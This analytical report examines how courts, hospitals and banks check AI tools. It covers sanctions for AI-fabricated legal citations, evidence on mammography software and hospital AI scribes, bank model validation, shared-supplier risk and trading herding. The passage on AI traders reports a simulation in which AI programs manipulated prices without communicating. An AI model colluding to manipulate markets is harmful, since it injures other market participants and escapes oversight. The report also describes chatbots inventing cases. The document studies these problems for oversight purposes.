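American judges can punish bad citations in many ways, and the largest penalties are severe. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, two lawyers in Oregon had to pay a total of $110,204 for citing 15 nonexistent cases and using false quotations. Of that, $94,704 went towards the other side's legal fees. The judge also permanently dismissed their client's claims. Judging by Langham's own numbers, a typical error seems to have become less likely to bring a penalty, though she reads the figures for 2025 and 2026 as a continuing crackdown.

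| American decisions | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a fine or other payment | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Some of the 2026 cases will lead to penalties later, so the true fall is smaller than it looks. Most fines are modest. Among the 97 payments in 2025, the most common range was $1,000 to $5,000. If checking a brief properly takes three hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, skipping the check gains her $900. If a $2,500 fine were the only risk, skipping would pay unless the chance of a fine were above 36%. She also risks losing clients and damaging her reputation, but a lawyer who works alone and has never met anyone caught this way may not give those risks much weight. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar view in March 2026, writing that "smaller fines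 have plainly been inadequate" and ordering two lawyers to pay $15,000 each.

Courts also respond inconsistently to bad citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority told a lawyer to take more care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* explains that the court in *Noland* refused to make the careless side pay its opponent's fees, because the opponent should also have caught the fake citations. That decision gives lawyers a reason to check the other side's work but removes the reward for finding fake citations.

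The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin's worldwide count for 2026 was 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November the fourth quarter had 117, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some of this decline is an artefact, because he keeps finding older decisions. The database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By the following October it held 939 from before 2026, going by the totals in *Commit or Abstain?*. About a quarter of those had been missing in December, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

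American lawyers, whom sanctions are meant to deter, had shown no clear improvement by October 2026. Langham counted 256 decisions involving them in the first 208 days of the year, or 1.2 a day. Vaquill's total had reached 361 by October, which implies about 1.4 new decisions a day since July, though some of these will be older decisions added late. Lee's British list grew from 76 entries in early September, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), to 100 by the end of October. He had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

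New filing rules came too late to explain much of the fall. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in late May 2026 to make filers verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. California's State Bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify their use of AI but decided the existing rules were enough. Courts often rule on fabricated citations long after the filing. In the Delaware case, the brief dated from the year before the fines, and in an Oregon appeal, the other side pointed out the fake cases eleven months before the penalty. Most of the decisions in the third quarter of 2026 therefore probably concern briefs written before Florida acted. Comparing Florida with similar states through 2027 would be a fair test of its rule.

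Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, although Liu and colleagues found a rise in fabrication in GPT-5.1, which is evidence against this explanation for people who use free chatbots. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about an error that no longer surprises them, which would keep some cases out of the database. If Charlotin is right, lawyers may be checking no more than they did before. When a model stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones, a quick search won't catch its errors, and an opponent who sees that every cited case exists has less reason to read them.

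## Hospital AI, local evaluation and the precedent of mammography software

Hospitals can keep using a poor tool for years, as they did with an early kind of software for reading mammograms, because they have no opponent looking for their mistakes. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the other side has every reason to notice, but a woman whose cancer a radiologist missed seldom learns whether software played a part.

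### Mammography software and Medicare

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. It did well on collections of test images, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare increased its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of the screening mammograms of women covered by Medicare.

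Money probably wasn't the only cause. Hospitals were replacing film with digital images in the same years, which made the software easier to run. But the payment came with every mammogram, so a hospital gained by using the software regardless of what its neighbours did or how little the software helped.

Three large studies then compared mammograms in ordinary practice with and without the software. The first covered 43 facilities in three states, seven of which installed it. The second, from 2011 and summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 90 centres, 25 of which used it. The third, by Lehman and colleagues, included 271 radiologists. Each study measured the share of cancers that radiologists caught and the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared.

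| Years | Mammograms | Cancers caught without software | Cancers caught with it | Healthy women cleared without software | Healthy women cleared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 429,345 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| 1998–2006 | 1.6 million | No clear change | No clear change | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| 2003–2009 | 625,625 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

The first two rows compare facilities before and after they installed the software. In the first, women at the seven facilities had about 20% more biopsies afterward, while the number of cancers found rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, a difference that could easily be chance. Lehman and colleagues later found no increase in false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, but they found no overall benefit either. Radiologists with the software did find more very early cancers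 confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.9), but some of those would never have caused harm.

The early tests had misled people because they measured whether the software marked cancers in selected images. It marked many of them, but it also marked many things that weren't cancer. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and she would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

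A radiologist could hardly have discovered from her own work that the software wasn't helping. In the third study, about five in every 1,000 mammograms came from women with cancer, so a radiologist who reads 2,000 a year sees about ten cancers. If the software lowered the share she catches by two percentage points, she would miss about one more cancer every five years.

One good piece of evidence favors the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized European trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one radiologist with the software could match two without it. The two methods found virtually the same number of cancers. Two readers usually catch more small cancers than one, so the software may well have helped. But most American hospitals were adding it to a single reader's work, not using it in place of a second reader, and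 the three large studies of that use found no gain.

The first of those three studies, published in 2007, was the first large warning, but use of the software kept rising. By 2012 radiologists were using it on 83% of the screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues drew on. Eight years after the warning, Imaging Technology News (2015) still described it as a tool "used on nearly all mammograms". It cost more than $400 million a year.

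In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Joshua Fenton urged Congress to end the payment. He also wanted society to withhold broad spending on new medical technology until large studies in real practice had shown that it works. That rule is hard to follow because Lehman and colleagues needed almost half a million mammograms read with the software, and nobody can collect those before many hospitals have bought it. An insurer could avoid this problem by paying for a new tool for only a few years, and only at hospitals that report their results.

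The MASAI trial suggests that newer software is better. But American hospitals could not have known in 2002 that better software would come. They bought the old kind because it was approved and earned them a payment, neither of which depended on how it performed in their own clinics.

### Two national surveys

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their information technology, and researchers have used the last two rounds to measure adoption of generative AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses answers from 2,174 hospitals in 2024, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025.

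| Hospitals using generative AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the electronic records system | 31.5% | 61% |
| Outside the records system | Not measured | 68% |
| Either | Not measured | 77% |

Only the first row uses equivalent measures for both years. Richwine and colleagues compare the 77% with the 2024 figure and conclude that adoption more than doubled and far exceeded hospitals' plans. On the narrower measure, adoption nearly doubled to 61%, only a little more than hospitals had planned. In 2024, another 24.7% of hospitals had said they would adopt within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%.

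The most common use in 2025 was the ambient scribe, at 73% of hospitals. A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors use the software, so the figure is a poor guide to how many patients' notes AI now drafts.

### Which hospitals test first

Local evaluation means testing an AI tool on a hospital's own patients and records for accuracy, bias and performance over time. Everson and colleagues had data on it only for predictive AI, the older kind that estimates, for example, which patients are likely to get worse. Their results therefore show whether a hospital habitually tested AI, but not whether it had tested its scribe. They counted a hospital as doing a check only if it applied that check to most or all of its predictive models.

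| Checks on most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals with such models | Already used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

About 80% of hospitals that did all three checks were using generative AI or expected to within a year, as were about 80% of those that did one, but the hospitals that did all three were slower to start. Among hospitals that had adopted it or were about to, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have adopted it already than those that did one, after Everson and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, finances and the supplier of the records system. The true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 20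 points.

Hospitals without any of the checks were the least likely to adopt. Those with one check were 23 percentage points more likely to have adopted or to be planning to. Hospitals that lack the staff to test software probably also lack the money and staff to introduce it. In 2024 only 16% of independent hospitals used generative AI, compared with 39% of those in multi-hospital groups.

Everson and colleagues correctly conclude that some hospitals adopt "without complete safeguards", but the table doesn't show a general rush by careless hospitals. Among hospitals that had predictive models and already used generative AI, 47% did all three checks, 30% did one or two, and 23% did none. Hospitals that did one or two checks fit the worry best, since they adopted fastest, and they make up about a fifth of the total. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether competition made them cut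 their testing short or they had never done more.

Thoroughness seems to have delayed the careful hospitals by about a year and cost them roughly $2,000 in billing per clinician. They may have wanted to see how other hospitals fared, as Everson and colleagues suspect, or their review committees may have been slow.

Federal figures from the same surveys suggest that hospitals are testing more of their predictive AI models, but that the share of hospitals doing any testing has barely changed. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested at least some of their models rose from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 79% also monitored at least some models after launch.

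Hospitals were adding uses quickly, and among those with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in the same year. Testing did not decline as uses multiplied, which counts against the view that competition is steadily weakening hospitals' checks, though only for the older kind of AI. The figures are also self-reported. One employee, usually the head of information technology, answered for each hospital, and in 2024 about 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The question doesn't measure the quality of the tests, so checking 50 old records counts as much as a six-month study.

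### What the accreditors ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which advises hospitals to ask sellers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Under the guidance, hospitals should match their monitoring to the risk after launch. They should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, and can check tools that help with paperwork "periodically".

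AI scribes, the most common generative tool in American hospitals, fall into the lighter category. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor reads each note before signing it. But other doctors rely on that note to treat the patient. If the software leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned and the doctor doesn't notice, the omission can affect later treatment.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the advice into a certification for hospitals. The certification is voluntary and covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The Joint Commission does not vet the AI products themselves, so a certified hospital can still use an inaccurate AI scribe.

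The certificate may matter more for competition than for safety, at least at first. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system in the country to earn it. A hospital that advertises its checks evidently expects somebody to value them. In the game between two firms, checking benefited a firm when clients could see which firm did it, and until now patients had almost no way to tell which hospitals checked. They can now see that a hospital has a process the Joint Commission approves of, but not how well it checks.

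### Errors in ambient scribes' notes

Researchers know much more about how much time AI scribes save than about how often their notes are wrong. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, point out that most studies have measured short-term effects on clinicians, such as hours spent on documentation and how burdened they feel. They call for research on the quality and safety of the notes.

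McLeod Health, a seven-hospital group serving North and South Carolina, shows that a hospital without a research department can test AI scribes before buying (Frost 2026, *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*). In spring 2024 three sellers came to record simulated visits, and McLeod tested a fourth seller's software on recordings of those visits. McLeod had written 15 scripts for common appointments in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, with difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Hospital leaders and clinical staff played the patients. The sellers had to hand over their notes at once, without editing, and 25 reviewers ranked the notes without knowing which seller had produced them.

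Unlike LCMC's pilots in New Orleans, this test could expose omissions, because the reviewers had watched the visits and McLeod had the scripts. But the reviewers ranked the sellers instead of counting errors. The winning seller's notes got 57 points and the next seller's got 44, which could mean that the winner's notes had fewer mistakes or only that they read better.

McLeod then bought the scribe that came second, so the most careful test of accuracy in the process didn't decide the outcome. The two leading sellers demonstrated their products inside the hospital's records system, and nearly 20 doctors watched both. About 90% preferred the runner-up, which could also summarise charts, respond to spoken commands and help with billing codes. Technical staff agreed, and the leadership cancelled a planned side-by-side trial. This may have been a reasonable trade, since a much better product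 could save more trouble than its slightly worse notes cause.

The 90-day pilot that followed measured mainly time, billing and satisfaction. The 18 clinicians who answered a survey rated the software's accuracy at a median of 7.5 out of 10. McLeod did only its usual audits of the notes. It opened the software to the rest of the system in January 2025, and 250 clinicians have since produced nearly 150,000 notes with it. Frost, who led the project, has since been invited to join the seller's advisory board.

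Fifteen notes from each seller could expose a bad product but were too few to estimate a good product's error rate. If a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of its notes, a set of 15 will contain no serious errors 46% of the time. McLeod could have learned more from a random sample of real notes. If a reviewer compares 300 notes with recordings of the visits and finds no serious error, the true rate is probably below 1%. At 20 minutes a note, that takes 100 hours. The 23 clinicians whose results McLeod analysed were together saving 83 hours a month, so the audit would have taken about as much time as their scribes saved in five weeks.

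Vanderbilt's health system in Tennessee moved much faster, giving a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at once on 15 January 2025 (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). By the end of March, 1,223 had used it, and it had contributed to a fifth of visit notes. Wright and colleagues tracked use, requests for technical support and clinicians' opinions. Of the 209 clinicians who answered a survey, 91% said they would be disappointed to lose the software. That is little evidence of accuracy, because people may like a tool whose mistakes they don't notice.

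Neither hospital group is known to have harmed anyone with its scribe, and neither published a count of errors. McLeod spent almost a year on selection and testing, while Vanderbilt turned its scribe on for everyone in a day, yet both began their wide rollouts in the same month.

### When clinicians lean on software

A doctor's review is the main safeguard against a faulty AI scribe or alert, so it matters whether doctors who use AI remain good reviewers. The Joint Commission and CHAI warn that overreliance could diminish the role of human judgment. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes. After centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths about a fifth less often when working without it.

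The study took place at four centres in Poland and compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it. Doctors did all 648 without AI, though they now had it for other patients. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

Other things changed between the two periods too. Counting the procedures done with AI, the centres performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients were also different people. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software wasn't there to prompt them, which would be easier to reverse. Testing the same doctors again after some months without AI would help distinguish the two explanations.

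Radiologists may also do worse while using mammography software. Lehman and colleagues separately analyzed 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to call a visible growth suspicious if the software hadn't marked it, which may explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about their result because it comes from a subgroup, and the sites may have differed in other ways.

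A hospital could watch for both problems by having clinicians do a random share of their work without AI and comparing the results. This is easy to do in colonoscopy, where the doctor does the whole procedure anyway. It is harder to justify once the software is clearly better than an unaided doctor, because some patients would get worse care so that the hospital could measure its doctors' skill.

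### What drives hospitals to adopt

The strongest predictor in the surveys is the company that supplies the hospital's electronic records. Epic, the largest American supplier, serves more than half of the hospitals that responded. In 2024, 49% of its customers used generative AI inside their records system, compared with 16% of Oracle's and 14% of Meditech's. Epic's customers tend to be larger and richer, but Richwine and colleagues allowed for that in the 2025 data and still found them 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than other hospitals. Belonging to a multi-hospital group added another 16 points.

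Epic doesn't make most of the AI its customers use. Among hospitals with generative AI in 2025, 85% used a product from an outside developer and 61% used one from their records supplier. The records supplier seems to matter largely because it decides how easily AI tools fit into a doctor's working day. When a tool appears as a new option in software the hospital already has, adopting it takes little effort, and the hospital may skip the stage at which someone would normally ask for a test.

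Staff demand is also a well-supported explanation for adoption. Yang and Graetz found that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic had installed an ambient scribe, or were installing one, by June 2025. After they adjusted for other differences, the rate was 73% among the quarter of hospitals with the most patients per employee and 62% among the quarter with the fewest. At McLeod, the pilot group's colleagues saw what it was getting and pressed for access before the hospital had finished its analysis. But overworked doctors can leave for a hospital that has a scribe, so staff demand partly reflects competition between hospitals.

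Payment explains the adoption of scribes less well than that of mammography software. Hospitals can earn more with a scribe even if Medicare pays no fee for each use, because fuller notes and extra visits bring in money. But Yang and Graetz put adoption at 29% among for-profit hospitals and 70% among non-profit ones, which is not what one would expect if that income were the main attraction. A few large chains own many of the for-profit hospitals, though, so a handful of decisions could account for the gap, and half of for-profit hospitals told the 2024 survey that they planned to adopt generative AI within a year. Hospitals also need money to buy the software, and adoption was about ten points higher among those with the best operating margins than among those with the worst.

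Rivalry for patients is the hardest motive to detect in these data. Everson and colleagues suspect that hospitals imitate one another, as they seem to have done with surgical robots, but neither survey analysis measured how many competitors a hospital had nearby. A partial test comes from critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and generally at least 35 miles from the next hospital, so they have few rivals for patients. They may have other reasons to adopt AI, since some belong to larger groups that choose software for them and they still have to recruit doctors. In 2025 they were only three percentage points less likely to use generative AI than otherwise similar hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for predictive AI was eight points.

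If suppliers drive adoption more than neighbouring hospitals do, testing on the supplier's side matters a great deal. DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor make up more than 80% of the AI scribes that Epic's customers have installed. Most of these hospitals would learn more from one thorough public test of each scribe than they are likely to find out alone, although each hospital would still have to check how its scribe handles its own patients' accents and doctors' habits. Without such tests, a fault in one of the three could reach hundreds of hospitals before any of them noticed it.

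## Model validation and shared AI systems in finance

Banks also buy much of their AI from a few suppliers, but they have a more established method than hospitals for testing a model before they rely on it. The method works well for models that turn a fixed set of facts into a number, but poorly for the generative AI that many financial firms are now adopting.

### How a bank validates a credit model

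Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year, using 20 facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments. The developers write down what the model is for, fit it to past loans and test it on loans they set aside. They also test it on loans from a later period, which is a harder test because the economy may have changed.

Validators who did not build the model then examine it. In SR 26-2, guidance dated 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other regulators describe three parts of this work.

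Validators look at the model's design, which the regulators call conceptual soundness. They ask why the developers chose the inputs and data, and which assumptions the estimates depend on. For instance, if every loan in the data dates from years of low unemployment, the model was built without any data from a recession. When a model's workings are hard to trace, validators can compare its estimates with those of another model.

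Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. Suppose a bank's model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3%. The bank expected about 300 defaults, but 390 occurred. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually keep the number within about 35 of 300, so the model is too optimistic. The bank might raise all its estimates, or rebuild the model if most of the errors involve one kind of borrower.

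The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because its customers, its products and the economy change. Regulators expect more rigorous work on a model that affects large sums than on a minor one.

### Why a language model is harder to validate

The bank might also want a general-purpose language model to answer its staff's questions about lending rules. Validators can change the credit model's 20 inputs one at a time and see how the estimate changes. But staff can type anything into the language model, and a small change of wording may change the answer, so any test covers only a tiny part of the inputs the tool will receive.

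Outputs are also harder to compare with outcomes. A default prediction can be checked against whether the borrower defaults, but no later event proves an answer about lending rules right or wrong, so someone who knows the rules has to grade it. The model may also answer the same question differently on different days.

The bank usually rents the model from an outside company, which may not disclose how it trained the model or on what data. Banks that buy conventional models have the same problem, and under SR 26-2 they should still learn about the design and check the accuracy themselves. But a supplier can also change a language model while the bank is using it. The Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that suppliers often make such changes at short notice. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, set up the consortium of bankers, technology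 companies and academics with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. If a supplier replaced a model every six months and withdrew the old version at once, a bank that needed three months for validation would spend half its time using a version it hadn't finished checking.

Most uses also combine several pieces of software. The tool for lending rules might search the bank's documents and pass the results to the language model. If an update makes the search software return last year's rules, the answers will be wrong even though the language model hasn't changed. In the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members recommend testing the whole system as well as each piece, because suppliers can update the pieces independently.

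The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought traditional validation would become unsustainable as generative AI spread, because such validation depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing results, monitoring, and limits on what a system may do.

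A bank that validates one use of a language model at a time can check each update by grading answers from the old and new versions. Suppose an update doubles the share of wrong answers from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would have to grade about 1,140 answers from each version. At five minutes an answer, grading both versions would take 190 hours. A bank could spend that time on a tool that informs lending decisions, but it is unlikely to do so for every update to dozens of minor tools.

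### Generative AI outside the American guidance

SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011, excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

Leaving generative AI out gives banks room to adapt. Rules written for credit models could force a bank to explain workings that nobody fully understands, without making the answers more reliable. The Bank of England's 2023 principles for model risk apply to any technology, so British banks have some experience of this. Members of the Bank's consortium said in June that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under those principles, which makes it harder to match the checks to the actual risk.

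The exclusion also means that American banks are adopting generative AI without an agreed standard for checking it. The regulators write in SR 26-2 that "increased competition" has helped drive banks towards new methods. If each bank decides what counts as enough testing, a bank that tests less can launch sooner, and its rivals have no benchmark for judging its testing. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must address the risks anyway, and the regulators agree.

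The exclusion removes less protection than it seems to, because SR 26-2 isn't binding even for the models it covers and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. But banks lack a shared description of adequate checking, which would help a validator who wants three more weeks of testing argue with a manager who wants to launch.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that it and other regulators would issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not issued it by early December, almost eight months later.

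By June, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) sets out how examiners should evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence" in areas such as lending and payments. It covers testing, suppliers and extensions to model risk management.

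If examiners apply these documents consistently, they could become the standard that SR 26-2 left out. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise thinks that examiners have usable tools. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to step in.

### What British firms know about their AI

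The most detailed recent figures on checking in finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. It had 196 respondents, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. The table combines results from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). High-materiality systems are those that firms consider most important.

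| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rate as high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Share of all AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality systems that come from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

Different firms responded in the two years, so the regulators advise caution about the trends. The number of high-materiality systems rose while their share of all reported systems fell by more than half, so the total more than doubled. Firms therefore have far more systems to check, and just over half of their most important ones now come from outside suppliers.

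Firms know AI from outside suppliers much less well than AI they build themselves. In 2026, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had built, but only 24% did for AI from outside suppliers. For outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, including at least a few firms that reported deep knowledge. Knowledge was already limited in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), where 46% of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used.

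Of the firms that answered the full questionnaire in 2026, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or principles, but only about half monitored their systems continuously. A firm that doesn't monitor may never notice that a supplier's update has made its tool worse. The survey doesn't show whether firms with more competitors monitor less.

Firms are more careful about letting AI act by itself. Although 80% had AI agents, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

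Participants in the 2025 roundtables also said that their risk departments' caution could delay AI projects, but disagreed about whether it was excessive. Slow contract negotiations and data-protection assessments also delayed projects. Firms have a reason to emphasise obstacles when telling a regulator what constrains them, but these accounts don't describe an industry that has abandoned its checks. Some participants asked regulators to share what they had seen firms do well and badly, and the FCA published examples in *AI in financial services* (October 2026).

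### The hurry to invest and the strain on reviewers

According to the February consortium minutes, some members attributed the speed of investment to "perceived first-mover advantages", even though there may be relatively few areas where AI can yet deliver value at scale. Other members doubted that going first matters as much in finance as in technology, and thought access to good, well-managed data matters more. They are probably right about most lending, where a slow bank can catch up by improving its own model.

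Members thought smaller firms were more willing to "fail fast" and more comfortable relying on outside products. They added that pressure to adopt quickly may make it hard for these firms to develop the necessary rules and skills in time. This is close to what critics of competition predict and comes from people who work in the industry, but it is opinion, and the minutes do not name the speakers. Staff from banks attended, as did staff from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which sell AI.

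Members also expected human review to become harder as firms use more agents and move them from back offices into markets. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the firm needs 21 people reviewing for eight hours a day. One member thought the number and variety of errors might make them hard to detect, so firms might have to monitor the components of a system in real time. In June, members suggested more simulated emergencies, in which a firm tests how a system responds to unexpected data.

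### From one firm's error to many firms' errors

When one bank validates its model badly, the harm mostly stays with that bank and its customers, but it can spread much further if other banks use the same supplier. In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance every year of a serious fault in its lending software. If the banks use separate systems, an average of one bank a year has a fault, and the chance that ten or more have one in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same system, there is a 1% chance each year that all of them have the fault at once. Each bank's own risk is 1% either way, so a bank that considers only itself has no reason to avoid the most popular supplier.

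Sharing a model can make a sound borrower more likely to be refused by every bank. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers. If their errors are unrelated, a sound borrower who applies to all three has a one in 1,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If the banks use the same model and it treats the borrower identically each time, the chance is one in ten.

Models from different suppliers can still make similar mistakes if they learned from similar records. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider whether its own models rely on the same data or assumptions, but it can't check this across the market because it can't see inside its competitors' models.

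Consortium members distinguished between failures that spread within minutes, such as an outage at a shared provider, and errors that build up slowly and may be noticed only when somebody compares firms. For example, if an update makes a shared model slightly more likely to reject self-employed applicants, each bank sees a small rise in refusals and may blame the economy. A regulator with figures from 50 banks would be more likely to spot the pattern. Members proposed more standardised reporting of AI incidents, which would complement the UK government's plan for firms to share errors anonymously.

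Britain's Treasury designated four shared suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them directly on 13 July 2026. This oversight covers the resilience of the suppliers' services, so it probably won't catch a model that runs without interruption but gives wrong answers. Banks remain responsible for their own checks. Among survey respondents, 40% rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

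### Herding among AI traders

Traders can also harm one another when their software has no faults, if their programs respond to the same signal in the same way. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell one unit of a share with equal probability. If their decisions are independent, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the typical gap between total purchases and total sales is √100, or 10 units. If the decisions of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, the typical gap among n firms is √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

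| Correlation between any two firms (ρ) | Typical gap between purchases and sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units |
| 0.1 | 33 units |
| 0.5 | 71 units |
| 1 | 100 units |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between two firms, but it more than triples the gap that other traders have to absorb. A larger gap moves the price more, and programs that sell when prices fall can then push the price down further, as older trading software has sometimes done.

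There is little evidence yet on how AI traders would behave. A Wharton School study simulated AI programs trading with one another and found that they could manipulate prices without communicating, by responding repeatedly to each other's moves. The study is described in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article drawing on a Financial Times report. Such behaviour is closer to collusion than to herding. Real markets are much more complex than the simulation, because people also trade in them and competitors try to exploit predictable programs, so the study is evidence that the behaviour is possible but not that it is likely. The same article reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI itself make trading decisions.

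Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate herding. They want to learn when AI agents would trade alike and make a crisis worse, and whether giving the agents different goals could prevent it. She reported no results. Her letter, dated 1 April 2026, answered members of Parliament who had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach.

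Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would put the financial system as a whole at risk. But she thought the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because more firms intended to use advanced AI. The October survey fits that assessment, since most respondents already had agents but very few planned to let them trade or make payments. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such risks, has asked for further work on agents in trading and payments.

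Some consortium members questioned whether AI would create new dangers in markets that already use trading algorithms. Others replied that AI is less predictable and may operate on a larger scale. Emergency controls are also harder to design for systems that many firms depend on. Members warned that a kill switch used to stop a faulty agent could also block payments across the financial system.

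## E-discovery: how lawyers learned to test search software

Lawyers relied on software to search documents for decades before they had a good way to test it. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute when the other side asks for them. E-discovery is this process applied to emails and other electronic records. A large company may hold millions of these records, far more than its lawyers can read, so software helps choose which ones they read or hand over.

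If the software misses a relevant document, the other side may lose evidence without learning that it existed. A company that hands over too much, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers, can lose privilege, the legal protection that would have kept those exchanges secret.

### A search that found a fifth of the documents

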